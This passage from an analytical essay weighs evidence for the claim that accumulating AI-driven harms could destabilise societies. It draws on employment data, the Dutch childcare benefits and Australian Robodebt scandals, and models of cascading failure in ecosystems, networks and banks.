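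Nobody has shown that AI has lowered trust in any country's institutions. Researchers have shown a capability that is strong in paid experiments and cheap to use, but it has yet to reach large audiences in a lasting way. An effect could exist unnoticed, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, ten times the 0.3 points in the example above. But an effect that small would take a long time to matter. If AI lowered trust by 0.3 points every year and none of it came back, a country would lose 3 points in a decade, a small fraction of the gap between Denmark and the low-trust countries in the pandemic studies. To produce the world that Kasirzadeh imagines for 2040, distrust would have to grow many times faster, and soon.

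## Whether job losses and biased decisions weaken societies: the evidence

Losing a job or getting a false demand for money from a government office harms people directly, whereas propaganda has to reach and persuade them first. Kasirzadeh counts both harms among the ways AI could worsen existing social strains. The evidence on jobs is mostly American and covers the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best evidence on automated decisions comes from the Netherlands and Australia, where governments wrongly pursued large numbers of citizens for debts.

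### Employment since ChatGPT

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. But the monthly figures swing widely, and the economy had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month during the year. Unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring, because retirement and the immigration crackdown have reduced the number of people looking for work. The national studies from Denmark and the United States cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no discernible link between AI and total employment.

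Many firms still don't use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and in September 2023, 3.7% said they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the share was 17% to 20%, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which probably raised the share (Federal Reserve, 2026).

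In the winter of 2025–26, 32% of workers had an employer that used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). This is higher than the share of firms using AI because big firms use it more than small ones. The 32% includes workers at firms where only one department uses a chatbot to draft letters. Slow uptake is one reason to expect societies to adjust, but it also means that small effects on employment so far are weak evidence of what will happen when most firms use AI heavily.

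Employers attributed 208,000 announced job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. A separate monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. Technological change is unlikely to be that erratic. These numbers partly reflect what companies choose to announce, and investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about poor sales.

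Layoff counts also leave out jobs that firms never fill. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

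### The gap among young workers

If firms are hiring fewer people because of AI, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in records from the payroll company ADP, using a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do and compared how employment changed in each group after November 2022.

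Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% up to June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

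The effect on total employment was small, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that uses government records instead of ADP's, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

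Remote work could explain much of the same pattern. A manager can teach and check a new graduate more easily in person than over video, so firms whose staff work from home have a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs easiest to do from home are also mostly the ones most exposed to AI. Financial analysts, for example, rank high on both measures, and electricians rank low on both. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in one model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

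When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own data, it explained much less. Among the youngest workers, the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrank only from about 18 percentage points to 15. Both results can be correct, because Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of juniors and seniors among people hired up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied the number of young people employed up to mid-2026. Remote work spread mostly in 2020 and 2021, so AI is a somewhat better explanation for a gap that was still growing in 2026, although firms may have taken years to change how they hire.

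Education is a bigger difficulty for the Stanford result. The gap halved to about 9 points when the researchers also accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. With controls for interest rates, education and remote work together, it was 8 points, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers reply that AI may affect occupations with more college-educated workers more strongly, because it is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the real effect. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have isolated what AI caused.

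In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. They think this may be the first summer in which enough firms used AI for the effect to be visible. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The rate was 7.3%, between the 6.3% of 2022 and the 7.8% of 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added almost two points, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

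A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can stay flat while careers get worse. The survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a rise of about one percentage point. Fairlie and Wu warn that the classes of 2027 and later may fare worse.

People who do lose jobs exposed to AI seem to have more trouble finding new work. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis in which workers displaced from such jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new ones than other displaced workers did. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later.

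The evidence is less clear outside the United States. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that youth unemployment has risen since 2023 in eight of the eleven world regions that the International Labour Organization tracks. It also quotes the European Central Bank's warning that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the European pattern to AI or to remote work.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations. Nobody has reliably separated its effect from those of remote work and the end of the pandemic boom, and there is no sign yet of a general loss of jobs.

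### Measured against 2040

Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario assumes the loss of nearly 40% of jobs. In the United States, which has about 160 million jobs, that would be about 64 million. To lose that many between the start of 2027 and the start of 2040, the country would have to lose about 400,000 a month for thirteen years. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, it lost about 350,000 a month for roughly two years.

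The gap among young workers cannot produce that on its own. If it keeps widening by four points a year, it will reach about 75% by 2040. Young workers in exposed occupations are about 57% of an age group that is less than a tenth of the workforce, so the loss would be about 4% of all jobs. This figure is too low if hiring fewer young people later causes a shortage of experienced workers, or if AI also takes over older people's work. Systems improved a great deal during 2026 and the payroll data stop in June, so the data can't refute a forecast for 2040. They do show that, for the scenario to happen, job losses would have to speed up so much that the change would be hard to miss.

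### What earlier shocks did to politics

Losing fewer than 40% of its jobs might be enough to harm a society's politics. The best-studied comparison is the growth of Chinese imports after 1990. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that this growth caused the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011.

| United States | Jobs | Share of employment |
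|---|---|---|
| A 40% loss, as in the 2040 scenario | 64 million | 40% |
| Losses to Chinese imports, 1999–2011 | 2.0–2.4 million | under 2% |
| White-collar shortfall in 2026, all causes | 1.5 million | about 1% |
| Announced layoffs that employers blamed on AI, 2023–26 | 208,000 | about 0.1% |

Job losses of under 2% seem to have been enough to change elections. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues compared elections from 2000 to 2016 in American areas whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition and areas whose industries did not. Exposed areas became less likely to elect moderates. Among them, mostly white areas turned to conservative Republicans, and mostly minority areas turned to liberal Democrats. The researchers call this "strong though not definitive evidence". In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Colantone and Stanig found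 a similar move towards nationalist and radical-right parties across fifteen West European countries, in the regions Chinese imports hit hardest.

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI than trade is. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that, in thirteen West European countries, people whose background made them more likely to lose work to robots were also more likely to vote for the radical right. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the preceding years. But Donald Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost any influence on voters could be said to have swung the result.

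This evidence comes from earlier shocks, and the effects of AI may differ. Import competition closed factories in particular towns, where the loss of one employer also ruined shops and the local tax base. AI has so far mostly affected young office workers, who are spread across large cities and can move more easily. Young people also vote less than older people. People can be angry about a closed factory, but someone whose job application gets no answer may not know that AI was involved. As Jedlička argued, the political effect depends on whom people blame.

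Fear of job losses might weaken societies before the losses themselves do. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports that 16% of workers in an OECD survey were extremely or very worried about losing their job to AI within a year, even though employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting it.

Voters who choose a new party because the old ones ignored them are using one of the means by which societies correct themselves, so a change in who wins elections does not by itself weaken society. The studies matter to the accumulation argument for two other reasons. Legislators who replace moderates find it harder to compromise, which could slow the response to the next problem, and job losses seem to reduce trust. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) found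 that trust in national and European political institutions fell as unemployment rose in European regions after the financial crisis. Trust between people, the kind more strongly linked with low infection rates during the pandemic, hardly changed. By that measure, unemployment damaged the less important kind of trust.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that job losses far smaller than 40% can strain a country's politics. If AI turned out to have caused most of the white-collar shortfall, the jobs lost to it would already be approaching the size of the China shock. The evidence does not support the claim that such strain leads to collapse. Every country in these studies still holds elections and changes its government through them.

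### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a computer model that gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to an official for checking. The model learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the officials got the score but no explanation of it. The Dutch data protection regulator ruled that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

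The authority used the model only to select whom to check, and its decisions after that ruined families. Under its reading of the law, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a parent the allowance for the whole year, and many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials labelled some of them deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from paying in instalments. In one investigation, started by people rather than the model, officials stopped payments to hundreds of families because they all used the same childminding agency. Parents lost homes and jobs, and marriages broke up.

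An early estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government's compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000. Statistics Netherlands counted over 1,000 children from affected families who went into care between 2015 and 2020, although some might have gone into care anyway.

The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of families in 2017, and in the same year one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the advice. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

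A lawyer for some of the parents, two persistent members of parliament, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL forced the matter into public view. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats in the general election, and he stayed in office.

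### Australia's Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight get less. To find overpayments, the government compared the income people had reported with the tax office's record of their income for the year. From 2015 it increasingly left the comparison to a computer, which divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

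A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The computer therefore assigns her A$1,000 of income in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported zero, and calculates a debt. The method works only for people with a steady income, and people on benefits are the least likely to have one.

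Before this, staff had checked such mismatches with employers. The new scheme told people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and treated silence as agreement. This removed the expensive part of the work, and the government went from about 20,000 interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told the official inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

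The government had reason to know that the scheme was illegal before it began. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point. The rulings were private, so other people with the same problem did not learn of them. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in a draft, but the department never asked for the final version.

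Victims organised online under the name #NotMyDebt, and journalists reported their stories. Legal aid lawyers then brought test cases. When the government cancelled one client's debt before the court could rule, the lawyers brought another case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averages alone. It began repaying people in 2020. After the 2022 election a new government set up a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, which reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

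### Both sides can claim these cases

Neither government needed advanced AI. Robodebt used simple division, and the Dutch model was an ordinary statistical one whose worst effects depended on a harsh rule and the officials who enforced it. A faulty formula harms more people than a clerk who misreads the rules because it affects everyone it processes, and this is the part of Kasirzadeh's account that these cases support best. They also fit her worry about trust, since the victims learned that their own state would treat them as cheats and hide the evidence.

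Both schemes ended, which supports the resilience side. Courts, reporters, legislators and inquiries played the corrective role that the resilience side expects of them, and the Dutch cabinet fell. But correction took years, and they had to overcome officials who withheld information and, in the Dutch case, judges who had sided with the authority. Compensation did not undo the loss of people's homes. Dutch trust in national politics fell steeply after 2020, but the pandemic, a very long cabinet formation and rising prices came in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall the scandal caused.

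We don't know whether better AI would make such errors easier or harder to correct. A competent modern system could read payslips instead of averaging a year's income. But a lawyer can explain what was wrong with Robodebt in one sentence, and would find it much harder to explain the errors of a system that weighs thousands of details and gives a plausible reason for every refusal. Victims given such a reason may never look for a lawyer. If many agencies and lenders bought the same model, its victims would also have few other places to apply.

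### Whether bias can destabilise a society

Robodebt, the larger of the two scandals, affected about 1.7% of Australians. Its victims were poor, and many of the Dutch victims were immigrants or their children. Biased systems usually harm people who already have little power, which is a large part of why the bias lasts and why it rarely threatens the state. For about seventy years, Southern American states kept most Black citizens from voting and gave their children worse schools, while the United States became the richest country in the world. Apartheid eventually produced unrest that the South African government could not control, but it ended through negotiations and an election rather than collapse.

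Severe discrimination can lead to war. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) compared ethnic groups around the world since 1946 and found that those excluded from state power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost it. Bias in a hiring tool or fraud model is far milder. It might worsen a group's existing exclusion, which could matter in a country close to violence, but most such countries are not among those that automate the most decisions.

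In most societies, bias mainly deepens injustice inside a state that otherwise remains stable. That is a serious wrong, worth stopping whether or not it adds to existential risk. As a stressor in Kasirzadeh's sense, bias is weaker than unemployment, which can reach people of every background within a few years. It is more dangerous where a government already controls the courts and press, because lawyers and reporters like those who ended Robodebt could not do their work there, and an error as simple as dividing annual income by 26 could go on for decades.

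## Whether connected systems absorb shocks or spread them

Fake videos, missing jobs and false debts all do harm, but none of them has come close to bringing down a country. The accumulation argument therefore requires that such strains worsen one another, while the resilience reply requires that other parts of society compensate when one part fails. Both depend on how those parts are connected. Engineers, ecologists and economists have studied for more than fifty years when connections absorb a shock and when they spread it. Their models describe generators, food webs and banks, so they can't settle an argument about whole societies, but they show what each side has to assume.

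### Chains and backups

Suppose a machine has 20 parts in series, meaning that it needs all of them to work, and each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that every part works is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, so the machine fails in about 18% of years. With 100 such parts, it would fail in about 63% of years.

Backups make a system less likely to fail. If a hospital has three generators, needs only one, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This assumes the failures are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that stops all three, such as a bad delivery of fuel. The chance of losing all three to that shared cause alone is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher. A fourth generator would barely help, because the bad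 fuel would stop it too, but running one generator on a different fuel would help a great deal.

Common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several backups at once, is the main weakness of any argument that counts backups. The size of the shared cause matters far more than the number of backups, even in a world with nearly 200 states and thousands of suppliers. Agencies that all buy the same AI model, for instance, could fail together if the model fails, like generators that share one fuel supply.

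Shared causes of failure are also hard to see in advance. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) describes carmakers that had tried to guard against supply interruptions. When the 2011 Japanese tsunami shut one factory, they discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from it. The paper also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of a firm's direct suppliers depended on the same supplier one step further back.

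### May's criterion

Ecologists once thought that complexity made nature stable. In 1955 Robert MacArthur made an ecological case for redundancy, arguing that a food web with more alternative routes for energy copes better with change. Robert May challenged this view in 1972 with a short mathematical argument. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne 2026) describes May's argument and half a century of objections to it.

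May imagined a community of S species in balance. Left to itself, each species returns to its usual numbers after a disturbance. He then connected the species at random. Any two interact with probability C, which ecologists call connectance, and the strengths of the interactions scatter around zero with a typical size s. When S is large, the community almost certainly returns to balance after a small disturbance if

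s × √(S × C) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1. The 1 stands for how strongly each species regulates itself. S × C is roughly the number of species that act on any given one, and the square root appears because random pushes partly cancel.

With 100 species and s = 0.3, if 10% of pairs interact, the left side is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, and the community is stable. If 20% interact, it is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, and the community is unstable. No species has changed and no single interaction has become stronger, so someone who studied the species or interactions one at a time would find nothing wrong. This is the best mathematical support for Kasirzadeh's idea that strains which look tolerable separately can be dangerous together.

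However, large, complex ecosystems exist. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) points out that species-rich, strongly connected rainforests tend to be stable, while sparse arctic communities often suffer large fluctuations and extinctions. The paper also shows that stability can increase with size and interaction strength even in random systems. May knew that real ecosystems persist. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) presents his model as a baseline, intended partly as a polemic, that challenged ecologists to find out how real ecosystems differ from random ones.

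Predator-prey relationships help explain how complex ecosystems can stay stable. More hares feed more lynx, and more lynx eat more hares, so each pair contains a self-correcting loop. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) found that with s = 0.5 and 10% of pairs interacting, a random community becomes unstable at 40 species, while a community of predators and prey stays stable up to about 300.

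Their result has a general form, which *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) lists among the criteria for different kinds of interaction. The left side of May's formula is multiplied by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between what one part does to another and what the other does back. If the two effects tend to have opposite signs, ρ is negative and the pair damps disturbances. If they tend to have the same sign, ρ is positive and the pair amplifies them. For the community of 100 species with s = 0.3:

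| How pairs respond to each other | 10% of pairs interact | 20% of pairs interact |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly amplify (ρ = +0.5) | 1.42, unstable | 2.01, unstable |
| No pattern (ρ = 0) | 0.95, stable | 1.34, unstable |
| Mostly damp (ρ = −0.5) | 0.47, stable | 0.67, stable |

The table covers much of the disagreement between Kasirzadeh and her critics. Her surveillance loop shows amplification, while Jedlička's examples of workers who organise against a harmful technology mostly show damping. If he is right about how people usually respond, AI could add many new connections between strains without making society unstable, but society may be unstable even with few connections if she is right. Nobody has measured ρ for a society, and the few loops they describe are not enough to estimate it.

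Thorne splits each pair of interactions into the exchange that balances out, as between predator and prey, and the imbalance left over. Only the imbalance matters in his simplest test, which guarantees stability if the combined imbalance is smaller than the self-regulation of the least regulated part. Strongly regulated parts can sometimes make up for a weakly regulated one, but only if the proportions between them are right.

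May's criterion covers only small disturbances close to a balance. In the picture of the ball and the valley, it can show whether the ball sits in a valley, but not how wide the valley is or what lies beyond the ridge. An unstable community may settle into a different balance or fluctuate for centuries, like the fir forests that Holling studied. So the mathematics can support the claim that strains feed one another, but it can't show that the result would be a collapse.

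### Accidents and attacks

In May's model, every species has about the same number of connections. In many real networks, a few hubs have a huge number and most members have one or two. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared simulated networks of both kinds, with 10,000 members and 20,000 links, and measured the average number of steps from one member to another.

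When they removed members of the network with hubs at random, the number of steps did not change, even after 5% were gone. Random removal mostly affects the many members with few links, and few routes pass through those. When they removed the best-connected 5% instead, the number of steps doubled, and after they had removed about 18%, the network broke into small fragments. The even network responded almost identically to random and targeted removal. Its routes lengthened steadily, and it fell apart when about 28% of its members were gone.

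They found the same contrast in a map of the internet from the time, with 6,209 members. Removing 2.5% of them at random, several times the real failure rate of 0.33%, did not change the number of steps, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

The resilience side often cites how well societies cope with accidents, but for networks of this kind that is little evidence of how they would cope with a deliberate attack. The trigger in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a deliberate attack, and AI could help attackers find the hubs. But defenders can look for hubs too, and protecting a few of them takes fewer resources than protecting everything. The model also leaves out repair, and it treats a longer route as damage, though a message that takes 12 steps instead of 6 usually still arrives.

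### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each member of either network works only if its partner in the other works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some members of the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other members off from the second network's main body, so they and their partners in the first network also fail. The process repeats until the failures stop spreading or both networks have failed completely.

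Mutual dependence makes the pair much more fragile than either network alone. If members have four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until about 75% of its members have failed, while two interdependent ones collapse after about 39%. The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas in the coupled pair about 31% of members are still working at the threshold for collapse and none are just beyond it.

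Hubs protect a single network against accidents, but they make networks that depend on each other more vulnerable. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected partner in the other, so a small failure there can disable the hub.

Of all the models, this one comes closest to Kasirzadeh's image of a glass that holds under pressure and then shatters. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, reviewed what happens when some members can keep working without a partner in the other network, as a server with its own emergency power supply can. The collapse was abrupt when 80% of members depended on the other network, but when only 10% did, the core shrank gradually, as in a single network. An abrupt collapse therefore requires heavy dependence as well as connection, so a society can guard against one by reducing dependence without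 cutting itself off.

Other researchers doubt that real power and communication networks fail in this way. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared the simple contagion model with models of how electricity actually flows. The grid alone was more vulnerable than the contagion model implied. But in most of their realistic cases, connecting the grid more closely to a communication network made it safer, because operators could see trouble and respond. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, traces the difference to whether a model assumes that a power station shuts down when its control unit fails. Coupling does harm if it does, but can help if the station keeps running.

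*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) also found a trade-off. Keeping two networks separate best suppresses their smallest cascades, but a moderate number of links between them best suppresses their largest ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which measures to prevent small blackouts increased the risk of large ones. A country could therefore have fewer and fewer minor failures while its risk of a major one grew, and the public would reasonably think things were improving.

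### Tuned to the expected shock

Long experience of one kind of danger can leave a system exposed to another. Carlson and Doyle call this pattern highly optimised tolerance. Their example is a forest where lightning strikes some areas more often than others. To get as much timber as possible, the forester cuts firebreaks where lightning is common and leaves large unbroken stands where it is rare.

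Tuning a system to the shocks it usually faces can leave it worse off when those shocks change. Suppose 90% of lightning strikes hit the western half of a forest, each strike burns one whole block, and the forester can divide the forest into only 12 blocks. His best plan is nine small blocks in the west and three large ones in the east. A strike then burns 6.7% of the forest on average, compared with 8.3% if all 12 blocks were the same size. If the weather changes so that half the strikes hit each side, the average rises to 11.1% under his plan but would still be 8.3% with equal blocks.

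In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle simulated planting a forest one tree at a time, always where the next tree would add most to the expected harvest. The resulting forests were dense and orderly, and kept over 90% of their area as timber after a typical fire. But a single tree growing in a firebreak could let a fire through, and changing the pattern of lightning made large fires common. Carlson and Doyle suggest that highways, computer networks, power grids and living things share these features, though they write that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

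Societies also adapt to past shocks. They build flood defences to the height of past floods and write banking rules after banking crises. The resilience reply relies on a record of recovery from the dangers that shaped those defences. If AI brings unfamiliar dangers, such as fakes that make people doubt genuine evidence, that record is a weaker guide. But some of AI's harms are familiar dangers on a larger scale, and existing defences would still help against those.

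Systems can be efficient without this kind of fragility. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) made the forester care more about avoiding disasters than about the average harvest. In a simulated forest, a strongly cautious design reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888 and removed any chance of losing everything. They also expect such designs to cope better with mistakes and changes in lightning patterns, because the largest blocks of trees are smaller.

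Both versions assume that one forester plans the whole forest. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) divides it among many owners, each of whom plants for his own benefit. As the number of owners grows, the firebreaks match the pattern of lightning less closely. Societies look more like this forest. A government that could plan for everyone could follow Newman and colleagues and give up a little average output to make the largest disasters less likely, but individual firms and states have less reason to do so.

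### Small losses and large ones

Banks are the clearest example of links that protect up to a point and then do harm. Because banks lend to one another, a troubled bank's creditors share its loss. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that the best pattern of lending depends on the size of the loss.

In their model, each bank must pay its depositors, staff and taxes before it repays other banks, and it has a little cash to spare after that. Suppose there are 20 banks with 1 unit of spare cash each, they lend each other enough for losses to spread, and one bank suffers a sudden loss. In one version, every bank lends equally to all the others. In the other, the banks form two groups of ten, and no bank lends outside its group.

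| Loss at one bank | Failures when all 20 are linked | Failures with two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 10 |

Ten banks together cannot absorb a loss of 15, but twenty can, so linking all twenty saves nine banks that would fail if the system were divided into two groups of ten. A loss of 25 is more than all twenty can absorb, so if they are all linked, they all fail. In the divided system, depositors and other creditors outside the failed group bear some of the loss, and the second group survives. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier called such systems "robust-yet-fragile".

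The threshold in the fully linked world is the number of banks multiplied by the spare cash of each, so it falls when spare cash falls. If all twenty banks ran their spare cash down from 1 unit to 0.2, the threshold would drop from 20 to 4, and a loss of 5 that once ruined a single bank would ruin all of them. This example puts numbers on the accumulative hypothesis. Small reductions, each harmless at the time, turn a modest shock into a fatal one, as Vredenburgh's example of falling bank reserves suggests. But the hypothesis requires the decline to be widespread. If half the banks had kept all their spare cash, the loss of 5 would ruin only about half of the twenty, mainly those that had run theirs down.

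The model's results depend on default, which is abrupt, because a bank that can't pay its debts in full sets off losses it would not have caused a moment earlier. In related work on firms that supply one another, where effects pass along in proportion, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that a ring of firms was as stable as any other evenly balanced network. So for applying the model elsewhere, it matters whether distrust spreads between institutions in proportion or only past some breaking point, and nobody knows which. This version of the model also takes lending as given, whereas real banks cut off a borrower they no longer trust. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, adds that the details vary with the model and with the kind of contract between institutions.

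### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim applies this research to civilisation as a whole. He starts from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. Manheim thinks a civilisation could also destroy itself with white and grey balls alone. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

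He uses farming to show how this might happen. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, the farmer may not know how much to water the fields, or be able to run the irrigation at all. The old tools and the people who knew how to use them are gone.

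His hypothesis depends on three assumptions, and he accepts that it fails if any of them is false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, must keep giving up resilience for efficiency. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that spare capacity becomes cheap. And fragility must stay hard to detect, so that some failures come as a surprise.

AI bears on all three assumptions. It makes supply chains with little slack easier to run, which fits the first. If it made the world much richer, as its developers hope, the second might fail. It might also undermine the third by helping engineers find hidden weaknesses before they cause trouble. Manheim mentions simulation and methods for proving software safe as developments that could reduce the danger.

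The strongest part of his paper is a contrast between ecosystems and the systems people design. Ecosystems become resilient without a plan because many different species can do similar work. A disease that kills one kind of pollinator leaves others. Engineers remove such overlap because it costs money, and the backups they do provide are often nearly identical to the original, so they can fail together, as two copies of one program fail on the same input. Designed systems can be very reliable, as computer networks are, but their reliability covers the faults their designers expected.

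Manheim doubts that competition between firms supplies the missing diversity, because global markets are consolidating and the banks of 2007 showed that large, complex firms can spread risk instead of containing it. Firms also invest too little in reliability. The worst that can happen to a firm is its own bankruptcy, so its owners have no financial reason to insure against the damage that the bankruptcy does to everyone else. These reasons apply less well to the differences between political systems that Jedlička describes, since no market pushes countries to adopt the same constitution.

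Fragile systems could fail often without ending civilisation, so Manheim adds three conditions for a collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler alternatives. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to grow far beyond what people can maintain or replace. Failures must also either trigger one another or share a cause. He concedes that if failures were independent, several large ones at once would be extremely unlikely.

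The second condition leads to his most surprising argument. Firms that invest moderately in safety prevent most small failures. With few failures to learn from, engineers keep adding layers, so the failures that do occur hit a larger and more tangled system. This resembles the finding about small and large blackouts, and it weakens the resilience side's tendency to treat a lack of failures as reassuring. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both frequent and rare failures would count as evidence of fragility.

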